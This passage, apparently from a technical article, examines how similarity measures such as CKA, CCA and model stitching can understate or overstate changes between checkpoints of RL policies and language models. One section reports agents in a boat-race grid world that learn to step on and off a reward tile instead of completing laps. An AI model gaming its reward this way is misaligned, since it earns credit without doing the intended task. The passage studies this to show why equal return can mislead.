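CKA = (9 + 0.96)/10 = 0.996.

The squared Procrustes distance also fails to reveal the change here. It is 0.004 out of a maximum of 2, even though the agent takes the wrong turn in every episode.

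More generally, if a layer has D equally strong directions and one of them reverses in a small share f of the states, CKA is about 1 − 4f/D. CKA therefore dilutes the change across both states and directions, while an average of action differences dilutes it only across states.

Computing CKA on the junctions alone would not help, because unit 1 has reversed at all ten of them and CKA ignores reflections. For two checkpoints from one run, it is better to calculate the squared distance between the old and new activations at each state. This distance is 4 at the junctions and 0 everywhere else, so sorting the states from largest to smallest distance puts the ten junctions first. In a real network, the activations will have drifted a little at every state, and the junctions will stand out only if their activations have moved more than the rest.

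Language models may have many such junctions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* cites earlier work which found that reinforcement learning mainly affects a minority of tokens, those where the model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens. Most of the other tokens would then be like the corridors of the maze.

### Near-perfect scores after reinforcement learning

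*PRISM* reports the most striking high scores for models that clearly improved. It followed three language models through mid-training (extra training on selected maths, code and science text) and then reinforcement learning. It computed CKA on 200 texts of each kind, averaging the activations over each text.

The CKA scores below are for the layer that changed most, on grade-school maths prompts. The pass rates are for 200 harder problems, with eight attempts at each.

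| Model and stage | Lowest CKA | Pass rate | Median answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, mid-training | 0.63 | 16.9% to 75.5% | 120 to 2,254 |
| Granite-3.3, reinforcement learning | 0.9997 | 75.5% to 79.5% | 2,254 to 1,700 |
| LLaMA-3.1, mid-training | 0.78 | 2.6% to 43.1% | 158 to 1,052 |
| LLaMA-3.1, reinforcement learning | 0.9996 | 43.1% to 64.6% | 1,052 to 1,188 |
| Nemotron-H, mid-training | 0.41 | 66.6% to 61.6% | 452 to 1,928 |
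| Nemotron-H, reinforcement learning | 0.9993 | 61.6% to 83.0% | 1,928 to 1,780 |

For Nemotron-H, mid-training lowered CKA to 0.41 and changed the pass rate by 5 points, while reinforcement learning left CKA at 0.9993 and changed the pass rate by 21 points. Ranking the two stages by CKA would therefore give the wrong order for their effects on accuracy.

But CKA may have measured the size of the change accurately. A pass rate is as coarse a measure of behaviour as an agent's return, and by other measures mid-training changed Nemotron-H's behaviour far more than reinforcement learning did. Mid-training made the model's typical answer four times as long, as it went from short solutions to extended reasoning, while reinforcement learning shortened the answers by only 8 percent.

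The low scores after mid-training also show that CKA can detect a large change in these models. With only 200 texts and very wide layers, sampling bias could raise the scores, but it can't fully explain a score of 0.999 if the same procedure also gave 0.41. Relative to their size, the weights also moved 580 times less during reinforcement learning than during mid-training in Granite-3.3, and 370 times less in Nemotron-H.

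*PRISM* also reports that reinforcement learning noticeably changed only about 5 percent of the weights. That figure is weaker evidence, because *RL's Razor* traced similar sparsity in its own models to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away very small updates. Training in a more precise format gave the same performance with no sparsity.

The models could still have changed in ways that the 0.999 score missed. They received fixed texts, including maths prompts, but the pass rate depends on decisions they make later, while writing their answers, and the probe states did not include those later states. Averaging over each text could also have diluted a change at a few tokens, as in the maze.

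All three models were about 0.0001 below a perfect score on Wikipedia text, and 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.0007 below it on maths prompts. Rounding makes the exact ratios unreliable, but resampling the texts moved the scores by only about 0.0001, so the difference between Wikipedia and maths is probably real. It is also expected, since maths was part of the training. Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints from the same stage would help show whether 0.0007 is a large difference.

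### Why other measures gave lower scores

Two other studies of reinforcement learning in language models reported scores of 0.94 and 0.716, compared with 0.999 here. The studies used different models, inputs and measures, so the differences in score are not evidence that reinforcement learning changed one model more than another.

| | Linear CKA | CKNNA | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
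| Models | Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H (8 billion parameters each) | Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) |
| Inputs | Wikipedia, web text, maths prompts | Random Wikipedia paragraphs | Maths prompts |
| What it compares | All pairs of texts, mainly along strong directions | Pairs of texts that are close neighbours | Which features are active at the last token of the prompt |
| Score after reinforcement learning | 0.9993 to 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0.716 |

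*RL's Razor* studied what models forget, so it measured the CKNNA score on text unrelated to the new task. Supervised models with similar accuracy on that task scored only 0.56, so the score is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changed on the new task. A model could score 0.94 on Wikipedia even if its policy for maths problems had changed a lot.

*RL's Razor* also gives a reason to expect a small change. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it produced itself, so each update mostly moves probability between answers that were already fairly likely. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would never have given. *RL's Razor* proves that, under idealised conditions and with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original. Real networks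 don't meet those conditions exactly, but if the result holds roughly, high similarity after reinforcement learning partly reflects a policy that changed little.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports the overlap of 0.716 and describes it as a turnover of about 28 percent of the active features. The overlap is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. Each activation has 32 active features, so if the overlap is an average over prompts, the two models typically shared about 27 of them, and about 5, or 17 percent, were new.

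Feature overlap can exaggerate small changes. The autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny shift can push the 33rd feature past the 32nd and count as turnover. CKA can miss small changes because it gives faint patterns almost no weight. The same internal change could score 0.999 on CKA and much lower on feature overlap. Running all three measures on one pair of checkpoints would show how much of the gap comes from the measures, but none of the three studies did this.

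### A shift that centring removes

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* includes an experiment that shows another gap in the usual measures. The experiment added the same vector to the original model's activations at layer 27 of 28 for every input, without changing the model's weights. The vector was the sum of the directions of the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened most.

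Accuracy counted as strict if the model both found the right answer and put it in the required format.

| | Original model | With the added vector | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy regardless of format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

The single vector matched the effect of reinforcement learning within the margin of error. Most of the gain came from presenting answers in the required format, not from solving more problems. Random vectors had no comparable effect.

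The experiment did not use CKA, but CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance all centre the activations, which removes any shift that is the same for every input. On a fixed set of inputs, all three would therefore give a perfect match at layer 27, even though the model now formats its answers correctly six times as often.

Training can also shift a network's average activations, and the study tracked its models by measuring this shift for each feature. Centring removes these averages, so an engineer who reports a centred score should also report the distance between the two checkpoints' average activations and compare it with the same distance for two neighbouring checkpoints.

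Overall, the evidence suggests that the internal change in these language models really was small. Adding one vector reproduced most of the effect of a short training run. The original models could also often solve the problems already. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tested an original model 64 times on each of 29 problems that it had got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once and succeeded on 23.5 percent of single attempts, so reinforcement learning had mainly made the right answers more likely.

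A small internal change can still make a large difference to what a model writes. In *PRISM*, LLaMA-3.1's typical answer after reinforcement learning was 1,188 tokens long, so even rare differences in token choice could add up.

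## When a low score overstates the change

A layer's activations can also change a great deal while the policy stays the same. In the four-state example, one unit became 20 times as active and the readout cancelled the change. CKA fell to 0.25, although no action probability changed. An engineer who relied on that score might discard a good checkpoint. Real networks have many more units, which gives them many more ways to change without affecting the policy.

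### Rescaled units

Many policy networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we multiply a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, its activation becomes c times as large in every state. If we then divide its outgoing weights by c, the next layer receives the same input as before.

Suppose a layer has p uncorrelated units of equal variance, and we multiply one of them by c. The formula for CKA becomes

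CKA = (p − 1 + c²) / √(p(p − 1 + c⁴)).

With 64 units, tripling one unit's activation lowers CKA to 0.75, and multiplying it by ten lowers CKA to 0.20. The policy stays the same and CCA stays at 1, however much the unit's activation is scaled up.

How far units drift in scale depends partly on the training settings. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, is smallest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, so it favours one scale for each unit. Without such a penalty, the loss is the same at every scale. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation before computing CKA removes these scale differences, but it also gives units that barely vary as much influence on the score as the rest.

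### Activity that the readout ignores

A layer can also gain new patterns that the policy doesn't use. For example, layers shared with the critic may start to encode the time left in the episode, which need not affect the actor's output.

In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) showed how far irrelevant activity can lower CKA. They trained recurrent networks on memory and decision tasks and penalised each new network for resembling an earlier one. With the wrong similarity measure, a network could avoid the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

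Their calculation starts with an old layer X whose activations vary along only k directions. The new layer Y contains the same k patterns, possibly rotated, plus d extra units that carry random noise of size σ. When σ is large, the noise dominates both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. With n probe states,

‖YᵀX‖² ≈ σ²d‖X‖²

‖YᵀY‖ ≈ σ²d√n.

The factor σ²d cancels, and ‖X‖² is at most √k times ‖XᵀX‖, so

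CKA ≈ ‖X‖² / (√n ‖XᵀX‖) ≤ √(k/n).

For 10 patterns and 1,000 states, CKA is at most 0.1, even though the changed network still contains everything the old policy used. The derivation assumes more noise units than states, and the score is lower with fewer noise units. The earlier formula for shuffled rows gives about the same score for two unrelated layers, so CKA can't distinguish the old solution plus strong noise from an entirely different network.

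Noise can lower CKA even when it is weaker than the useful patterns. Suppose a 64-unit layer has 10 useful patterns of equal strength, one per unit, and its other 54 units change from silent to noisy. Measured over many states, CKA between the layer before and after the change is 0.86 if each noisy unit has half the standard deviation of a useful pattern, 0.40 if it has the same standard deviation, and 0.11 if it has twice as much.

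Linear regression can show whether the old patterns survive. Predicting the old layer from the new one gives an R² of 1, while predicting the new layer from the old one gives only about k/n, because the old layer contains no information about the noise. Running both regressions can therefore distinguish a layer that has gained patterns from one that has lost them. There must be many more states than units, since otherwise either regression can fit perfectly by chance.

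Qian and Pehlevan also conclude that noise drives RSA towards zero as the number of states grows, but their formula, the cosine between two lists of squared distances, doesn't support this. Strong noise makes all pairs of states about equally far apart, and the formula then reduces to the mean of the old layer's squared distances divided by their root mean square. Adding states doesn't shrink that ratio, which is about 0.91 for ten equally strong Gaussian patterns. A version of RSA that uses ordinary correlation would fall, because it subtracts the average distance first.

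### Moving a few states

CKA can also collapse when only some of the states move. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a copy of a layer in which a share ρ of the states stay where they are and the rest all shift by the same distance in the same direction. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the shift has no effect on the output. They proved that as the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

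ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √PR.

Here m is the average activation of the states that stayed, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activations after centring, and PR is the original layer's participation ratio. The limit is usually low because, after a large shift, nearly all of the copy's variance lies along one direction, which only separates the states that moved from those that stayed. CKA then compares the whole original layer with that yes-or-no pattern.

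Davari and colleagues tested this on 20,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, half in one cube and half in a second cube beside it. They then moved the second cube away from the first. The points within each cube kept the same positions relative to one another, and the two cubes remained separate, but CKA still dropped below 0.2 after a fairly short move. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement. The radial basis function version of CKA also fell, except with a very narrow kernel, which compares only close neighbours. In a policy network, the two cubes could represent a layer's activations in two rooms. Training could move these two groups of activations further apart while the agent acts in each room as before.

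In the extreme case, only one state moves. If it started at a typical distance from the average, CKA approaches √PR/(n − 1) as it moves farther, which is 0.0003 for n = 10,000 states and a participation ratio (PR) of 10. If the state moves in a direction the layer did not use before, it has to move roughly 74 times the typical distance from the average to lower CKA to 0.5. With 100 probe states, it has to move only about 7 times that distance, so a single odd frame can lower CKA much more easily when the probe set is small.

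Davari and colleagues also tested a trained image classifier, using its activations for 10,000 images in the last layer before the output. They shifted the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped to almost 0, even though a single linear classifier could label more than 90 percent of the images correctly both before and after the shift.

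In those tests, they moved the activations by hand. They also continued training a classifier to keep its original outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers to chosen values. Accuracy was 85.9 percent originally, 85.4 percent after they made the layers as dissimilar as possible, and 85.5 percent after they made them as similar as possible. They could also make the table of scores resemble a picture of a Christmas tree or a sword. In the network with similar layers, training had moved the activations for a group of images from one class far from the rest, although the objectives didn't specify that method.

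This experiment compared layers within one network, and similar accuracy does not guarantee identical outputs. Training also explicitly rewarded changes in CKA, which ordinary fine-tuning does not. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But they also cite work on very wide networks in which a few dominant inputs caused high CKA between many layers, so a small group of inputs can control the score even when nobody intends it.

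### Nearly equal probabilities and unrelated layers

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines when a network's output probabilities determine its last hidden layer, the one closest to the output. In the models it covers, each input has a vector of M activations, f, and each possible output has a vector of weights, g. The logit of an output is the inner product of f and g. A policy with a finite set of actions has this form if its final layer has no bias terms, or if one of the activations is always 1.

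If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, their activations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. This earlier result requires "diversity", meaning that the activation vectors vary along all M directions and so do the differences between the output vectors, which takes at least M + 1 outputs.

Even policies with identical action probabilities may not have linearly related activations. Most game-playing policies have too few outputs to constrain every direction of the last hidden layer. With ProcGen's 15 actions, the probabilities depend on at most 14 directions of that layer. If the layer has 64 units, the other 50 directions can change freely without affecting any probability. Language models usually have enough outputs to avoid this problem. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and activation vectors with at most a few thousand entries.

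Nielsen and colleagues then asked what happens when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They proved that, with at least M + 1 outputs, one can find two models whose KL divergence is as small as desired and whose activations are far from any linear transformation of each other. The construction for M + 2 or more outputs works like this:

1. Give every output vector the same length, and place each input's activation vector closest in angle to one output vector, which makes that output the most likely.
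2. Make a second model by shuffling the output vectors among the outputs. Move each activation vector so that it keeps its length and its angle to the vector of its most likely output.
3. Lengthen all the output vectors in both models. The activations stay where they are, but both models become more certain of the same outputs, so the KL divergence between them approaches 0.

In a simulation, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. Mean CCA never exceeded 0.001, even though CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation and so should be the least strict measure here.

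Two policy networks can agree on the most likely action but disagree on the unlikely ones, to which KL divergence gives almost no weight. Suppose one agent goes left with probability 0.999, right with probability 0.0009 and waits with probability 0.0001, and a second agent has the probabilities of going right and waiting swapped. The KL divergence between them is only 0.002, and they behave almost the same. But if a door later blocks the way left and further training discourages that action, the first agent is more likely to try going right and the second to wait.

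For the link to hold again, two models must also be close in their log-probabilities, including those of unlikely outputs. Nielsen and colleagues define a log-likelihood variance distance to measure this. For each output, it scales each model's log-probabilities by how much that model's log-odds vary, takes the difference between the two models, and computes the standard deviation of that difference over inputs. It does the same over outputs for each input. The distance is the largest of these values, along with two lightly weighted terms that make it a true metric. In the simulation above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while KL fell almost to zero.

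They proved that if this distance is at most ε, a CCA-like measure of dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of activations. The theorem needs stronger conditions than diversity. The weights and activations must vary in all directions for every relevant choice of reference output and input, and no output may have constant log-odds. The measure also compares the activations only after each model's own final weights have converted them into log-odds. The guarantee is weak for ordinary networks. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so with 64 activations the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.008.

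Training does not necessarily produce such extreme pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two units in the last hidden layer and found some that arranged the classes in different orders. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean CCA of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their accuracy was similar but their probabilities were not. On a simple artificial task, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations. The theorem shows that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar layers, but it does not show that dissimilar layers are common among trained policies with a small divergence.

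### Changing the layers while holding the outputs fixed

Hessian null-space continuation, which Huang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, starts with one trained network and finds others nearby that have the same outputs but different activations.

The method defines a loss equal to half the average squared difference between the current outputs and the original ones, on a fixed set of inputs. At the start, both the loss and its gradient are 0. A small change δ in the weights therefore raises the loss by about

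½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Directions with large eigenvalues of H change the outputs quickly, and directions with eigenvalues near 0 hardly change them. In a memory network with 4,611 weights, the effective number of sharp directions was only about 23.

The search repeats three steps:

1. Move the weights a short distance along the flat directions.
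2. Take a few steps of gradient descent on the loss, to bring the outputs back towards the original ones.
3. Recompute the flat directions from time to time, because they change as the weights move. If the loss exceeds a limit, undo the move and try a shorter one.

The search can move at random or optimize an objective, such as lowering CKA with the original network. With an objective, it follows the objective's gradient but shrinks the gradient's component in each sharp direction. Storing the full Hessian of a vision network with 22 million weights would take about 2 petabytes. The method instead uses only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as one gradient.

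Huang and colleagues first applied the method to the small recurrent networks that remember three binary values. Random walks lowered CKA about as much as training from a new seed does. Walks designed to lower CKA reduced it several times as much, even though they changed the weights less than the random walks did. After 8,000 more steps of ordinary training, the altered networks had improved on the task but were no closer to the original network.

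The vision network was a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The search kept the network's logits nearly fixed on 512 images from another collection while lowering the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original. The final score was lower than those of all seven other trained models in the comparison, and even lower than that of an untrained transformer. The weights had changed by only 1.3 percent, and ImageNet accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point.

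Damage to the network does not explain the low score. When Huang and colleagues added random noise to the original weights until accuracy had fallen by the same amount, CKA stayed above 0.98. On four other test sets not used in the search, the altered networks also tended to get the same images right and wrong as the original, at least as consistently as networks that had repeated the last stage of training with a new seed.

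The method can also raise similarity. A search that steered this vision network towards a larger one raised the average CKA between the two from 0.78 to 0.96, while the smaller network kept 96 percent of its predictions on the images used in the search.

These results show that two networks can have a very low CKA and still produce almost the same outputs, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary training. Independently trained memory networks were all fairly similar to one another, and only the deliberate searches produced much larger differences. Two checkpoints from a normal run are therefore unlikely to differ that much by chance.

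### The same return with a different policy

A search that holds outputs fixed is much more restrictive than one that holds only a score fixed. Huang and colleagues measured the difference on the vision network, using 512 labelled ImageNet photographs. They ran separate searches that held fixed all 1,000 logits for each image, the loss on each image, or only the average loss. The table below gives the share of these images whose top prediction stayed the same. CKA is again the highest score between any two layers.

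| Held fixed | Numbers held fixed | CKA 0.8 | CKA 0.6 | CKA 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | 512,000 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Loss on each image | 512 | 91.6% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Average loss | 1 | 83.1% | 81.1% | 79.3% |

A large fall in CKA hardly affected the predictions when all the logits were held fixed, but about a fifth of the predictions changed when only the average loss was held fixed. This happened because the network could make new mistakes on some images and correct old ones on others without changing the average. Average return is also a single number, so a policy's actions can change in the same way while its return stays the same.

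Huang and colleagues searched for reinforcement learning policies that took different actions while keeping an estimate of the return fixed. Their experiments show that a policy can change when the estimated return does not. The researchers measured the change in action probabilities and did not report CKA, so the experiments do not show that activations can change while the policy stays the same.

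One agent, a simulated fly, had to follow an odour to its source in the wind. The original agent flew straight upwind when it smelled the odour and swept from side to side when it lost the trail. The new agent moved along the edge of the plume and swept less often, but its return was similar. It coped better with conditions that neither agent had trained on. When the odour was sparse or the wind noisy, the original agent failed in every episode, while the new one sometimes found the source. When the wind changed direction halfway through, the new agent succeeded more than twice as often. However, the success rate collapsed in all conditions when the search continued too far.

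The result was similar for a four-legged robot. Under the new policy, the robot moved its legs with different timing but walked about as fast and earned about the same return. Random changes that altered the actions by the same amount reduced its return by more than half. The two policies also failed in different ways. Under the original, the robot sometimes stood almost still for a whole episode. Under the new one, it did so less often but sometimes ended an episode early by rearing up too high.

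The boat race shows why equal return can be misleading. In this grid world, an agent should travel clockwise around a track of eight tiles. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 when it enters one of four arrow tiles while moving clockwise. A lap takes eight steps and earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. Stepping on and off one arrow tile earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, which is also half a point per step, but the agent makes no progress.

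Huang and colleagues trained ten agents by rewarding their actual progress, and all ten learned to go around the track. The search then looked for different actions that earned the same points. Three of the ten agents ended up stepping on and off a single tile. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing the intended task. If an engineer compared only the points of such an agent and its original, any fall in similarity would seem to overstate the change, even though the agent had stopped going around the track.

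### Reasons not to dismiss a low score

Even if two networks have the same outputs on every probe state, a difference in their layers can affect what they do elsewhere. As described earlier, some of the altered memory networks recovered less well from disturbances or lost their memories sooner. Huang and colleagues also gave them unusual inputs. During training, each input was a pulse of fixed strength. With weaker pulses, two of the three altered networks became inaccurate before the original did. With stronger pulses, only the network from the random walk got worse. When pulses were rare, the first to fail was a network from a search that aimed to change how activity evolved over time. All of these networks had been at least 99 percent accurate on the usual test.

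A different internal solution can also be an advantage. To avoid the noise loophole, Qian and Pehlevan penalised new networks if their activations could predict the old network's, apart from the part that the output needed. Ordinary networks remembered an angle by holding a steady pattern of activity, whereas one of the penalised networks used a rotating pattern. It did much better than ordinary networks when the noise and the memory period were both at their greatest, but much worse when the memory period was short. Ordinary networks were usually better under the training conditions. The networks had only similar performance, not matched outputs, but their different activations were a sign of different abilities.

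The layers may also affect what an agent learns next. Halvagal and colleagues' DQN agent grouped symmetric positions in a maze, while their PPO agent grouped positions with the same best action. These groupings are very different. Only 2.4 percent of all pairs of positions were symmetric, while 30 percent shared a best action, and only 5 percent of those that shared a best action were also symmetric. DQN and PPO agents also differed in this way in a pole-balancing task and, less clearly, in the Atari game Pong.

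Halvagal and colleagues tested whether this affected learning in three Atari games with mirror symmetry: Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong. They trained agents on one game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layers and trained them on another. Over the first 20 million steps of the new game, the earlier training generally helped DQN and a related algorithm, but mostly made no difference to PPO or slowed it down. The benefit was greatest going from Space Invaders to Breakout, which share an axis of symmetry. Going from Space Invaders to Pong, which has a different axis, did not help.

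We would expect that pattern if DQN had learned something about symmetry that it could reuse. But it is a correlation from three training runs per condition, and DQN and PPO differ in much more than their representations. A more direct test would be to train PPO to represent symmetric states alike and see whether it then transfers better. These results are a reason to check a changed representation before further training, but they don't show whether the change itself will help or harm.

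### How the measure affects the reported change

A low unit-by-unit similarity score can overstate how much a policy has changed. Suppose training rotates each pair of units in a layer by 60 degrees and rotates the readout weights to match, so the policy stays the same. If the units were uncorrelated and equally active, each unit's correlation with its old self is now cos 60°, or 0.5. The squared distance between the old and new activations, ‖X − Y‖², is as large as ‖X‖². But CKA and CCA are both 1, and Procrustes distance is 0, because all three ignore rotations.

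Unit-by-unit drift still matters to anyone who relies on particular units or directions. For instance, an engineer might have fitted a linear probe to the old layer to detect when a robot is about to drop an object. After the rotation, the layer contains the same information in different directions, so the probe could fail even though CKA has not fallen.

Even measures that ignore rotations can disagree. Huang and colleagues ran two kinds of search on the vision network, one to lower CKA and the other to change which images were each other's nearest neighbours. The searches that lowered CKA also changed the nearest neighbours. The other searches produced networks that were far apart when compared by nearest neighbours but all still close to the original when compared by CKA.

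## What to do when activations and behaviour disagree

An engineer can compare two checkpoints by activations and by behaviour, and judge each result "similar" or "different" against reference values such as ordinary drift. Each of the four possible outcomes has several possible explanations, and a further test can often distinguish between them.

| Activations | Behaviour | Explanations still open | Next test |
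|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Little has changed, or the tests left out the situations that changed | Start both policies from altered states |
| Similar | Different | The readout changed, or the layer changed in weak directions, in a few states or in its average | Restore the old last layer, and find the states with the largest plain squared distance |
| Different | Similar | The readout cancelled the change, the policy ignores the new activity, or the behavioural test was too coarse | Compare action probabilities, then join each checkpoint's early layers to the other's readout |
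| Different | Different | The change in the layer altered the policy, or the two changes are unrelated | Swap blocks of layers to find which ones carry the new behaviour |

When CKA falls and the policy also changes, the result is easy to misread, because the two changes can have separate causes. Suppose fine-tuning rescales many hidden units, the readout cancels the rescaling, and one bias in the final layer also rises, so that the agent goes left more often. The rescaling lowers CKA, but the new behaviour comes entirely from the change in the bias.

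### Swapping parts of two checkpoints

Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the readout of another. The old policy is g(f(s)), where f is the early layers and g is the readout, and the new policy is g′(f′(s)). Stitching produces two hybrids, g(f′(s)) and g′(f(s)). The engineer runs both in the environment, measures their returns and compares their action probabilities with those of the original policies. The change is in the readout if g(f′(s)) behaves like the old policy, and in the early layers if it behaves like the new one.

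Two checkpoints from one run usually have units that still line up, so the engineer can try connecting the early layers of one directly to the readout of the other. For the hidden change in the four-state example, the old activations produce the right actions with either readout, and the new activations produce the wrong actions with either. The change must therefore be in the early layers, even though CKA was 0.9999.

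Joining the parts directly is misleading for the overstated change, where unit 2 became 20 times as active and the readout compensated. Suppose the original logits differ by 1, so the agent picks its preferred action with probability 0.73. With the new activations and the old readout, the logits differ by 20 and the agent almost never picks the other action. With the old activations and the new readout, they differ by 0.05 and the agent chooses almost at random. The two original networks have the same policy, but neither hybrid reproduces it. Adding a map between the two parts that rescales unit 2 fixes this.

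Swaps can also locate a change more precisely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 64-layer code-writing model that differed in how often their programs ran out of time. Swapping layers 24 to 31 accounted for about half of this difference, and swapping layers 16 to 47 accounted for all of it or slightly more. Swapping the outermost layers had almost no effect. The size of the weight changes would have been a poor guide, because layers 24 to 36 had changed only slightly more than average.

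Similarity scores are also a weak guide to where training changed a network, because changing one layer can alter the activations of later layers, as it did in Takagi's transformers. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) trained one layer in the movement module of a robot policy, along with a separate network that edits the policy's actions. This performed about as well as full fine-tuning. The update also redistributed attention in later layers whose weights were frozen, so CKA could fall in layers that were not trained. Restoring the trained layer's original weights would restore the original policy network exactly.

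A swap needs its own controls. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) replaced the attention patterns in chosen layers of one language model checkpoint with those of another. Swapping a checkpoint's own patterns back in reproduced its normal logits to four decimal places, which showed that the procedure itself did no damage. Random sets of six layers from outside the suspected region all scored below 0.3 on the study's measure of transferred behaviour, while the suspected middle layers scored 0.48 to 0.78 in three further comparisons. In an earlier run, a programming error made six of the eight random sets overlap the suspected region, so it is worth checking which layers a random control contains.

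### Stitched agents in CarRacing, Pong and LunarLander

The units of separately trained agents don't correspond, so joining two such agents usually requires a map between them. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) splits PPO agents for the driving game CarRacing into an encoder (the convolutional layers) and a controller (the rest). The agents had trained with different grass colours, camera distances or driving tasks.

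R3L describes each observation by its similarity to a set of reference observations, called anchors. If x is the encoder's activation vector for an observation and a₁ to a_d are its vectors for the anchors, the controller receives

z = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_d)).

Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them by one positive number leaves these cosines unchanged, so two encoders that differ only in those ways give the controller the same input. But the controller has to train on z from the start, so R3L does not help with two checkpoints of an ordinary agent.

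Semantic alignment for policy stitching (SAPS) works on agents that are already trained. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of matching observations by recolouring images or by replaying the same actions in two versions of the game. They then fitted a map Rx + b from one encoder's activations x to the other's, where R is a matrix and b a constant vector.

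The table gives average scores for encoders trained on green grass. The last column is for an unstitched agent trained on the same task with green grass.

| What the controller trained on | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task, green grass, another seed | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 |
| Standard task, red grass | 167 | 787 | 786 | 829 |
| Standard task, blue grass | −4 | 794 | 829 | 829 |
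| Slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |
| Reordered actions | 106 | 781 | 846 | 879 |
| No idle action | 213 | 824 | 781 | 889 |

Joining two agents directly failed even when they differed only in their seed. With a map, most hybrids drove nearly as well as an ordinary agent. The R3L hybrids did worse at slow driving, but part of that loss came from training, because unstitched R3L agents scored only 624 on that task.

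SAPS worked much less well in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft on a platform. On a white background, ordinary agents scored 221, SAPS hybrids 19 and directly joined hybrids −413. With a controller trained under weaker gravity, SAPS scored −242, hardly better than the −276 for direct joining. Yet across the two games, alignment had raised the average cosine similarity between activations for matching observations from 0.23–0.30 to about 0.92–0.99. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a slight mismatch is enough to send the lander off course, while a car can recover from a small mistake.

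R3L had similar trouble with Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, unstitched R3L agents averaged 20 or 21, while hybrids averaged between −7 and 8 with standard deviations of 17 to 20. A spread that wide on this scale means that most hybrids either won easily or lost badly, so an engineer should report each hybrid's return as well as the average.

These experiments show that a simple map can make separately trained agents interchangeable in a forgiving environment. Neither study joined two checkpoints from the same run, which should be easier.

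### Why success with a flexible map proves less

Because a rotation preserves distances, it cannot strengthen a faint pattern or remove a strong one. If a rotation restores the old behaviour, the new layer still has the patterns the old readout uses, at roughly their old strengths. An affine map, which multiplies the activations by any matrix and adds a constant, can amplify a faint pattern a thousandfold and delete everything else. If an affine map restores the behaviour, that shows only that the information is still somewhere in the layer.

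Almudévar and Ortega prove that allowing more kinds of map can never lower a similarity score based on how well one layer reconstructs another. In every pair of layers they tested, affine maps scored highest, followed by rotations with rescaling and then rotations alone.

The result also depends on how the engineer fits the map. Direct matching makes the mapped activations as close as possible to those the receiving readout normally gets, while task training adjusts the map until the hybrid performs well. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods within single image classifiers, where each layer should match itself best. Directly matched maps passed this test every time. Task-trained maps passed it 63.75 percent of the time in one convolutional design and 24.17 percent in a small transformer. Their explanation is that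 task training tends to produce activations that give the right answers but are unlike any the receiving layers normally get.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network on plain patches of colour and used a trained map to join it to a classifier of greyscale digits. Each colour stood for one digit, so the map only had to turn each colour into activations that the classifier would label as that digit. Accuracy rose from 99.0 to 100 percent, although the images contained no digits. Even clusters of random numbers could replace the first network. A map trained on reward could likewise let a hybrid agent act well when the two policies it joins have little in common.

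The four-state example shows the same problem on a small scale. After the hidden change, the layer carries no linear information about the pattern the old readout needs. A directly matched map therefore sets unit 2 to zero in every state, and the agent has no preference. An affine map trained on reward can still get three of the four states right, one more than the new policy.

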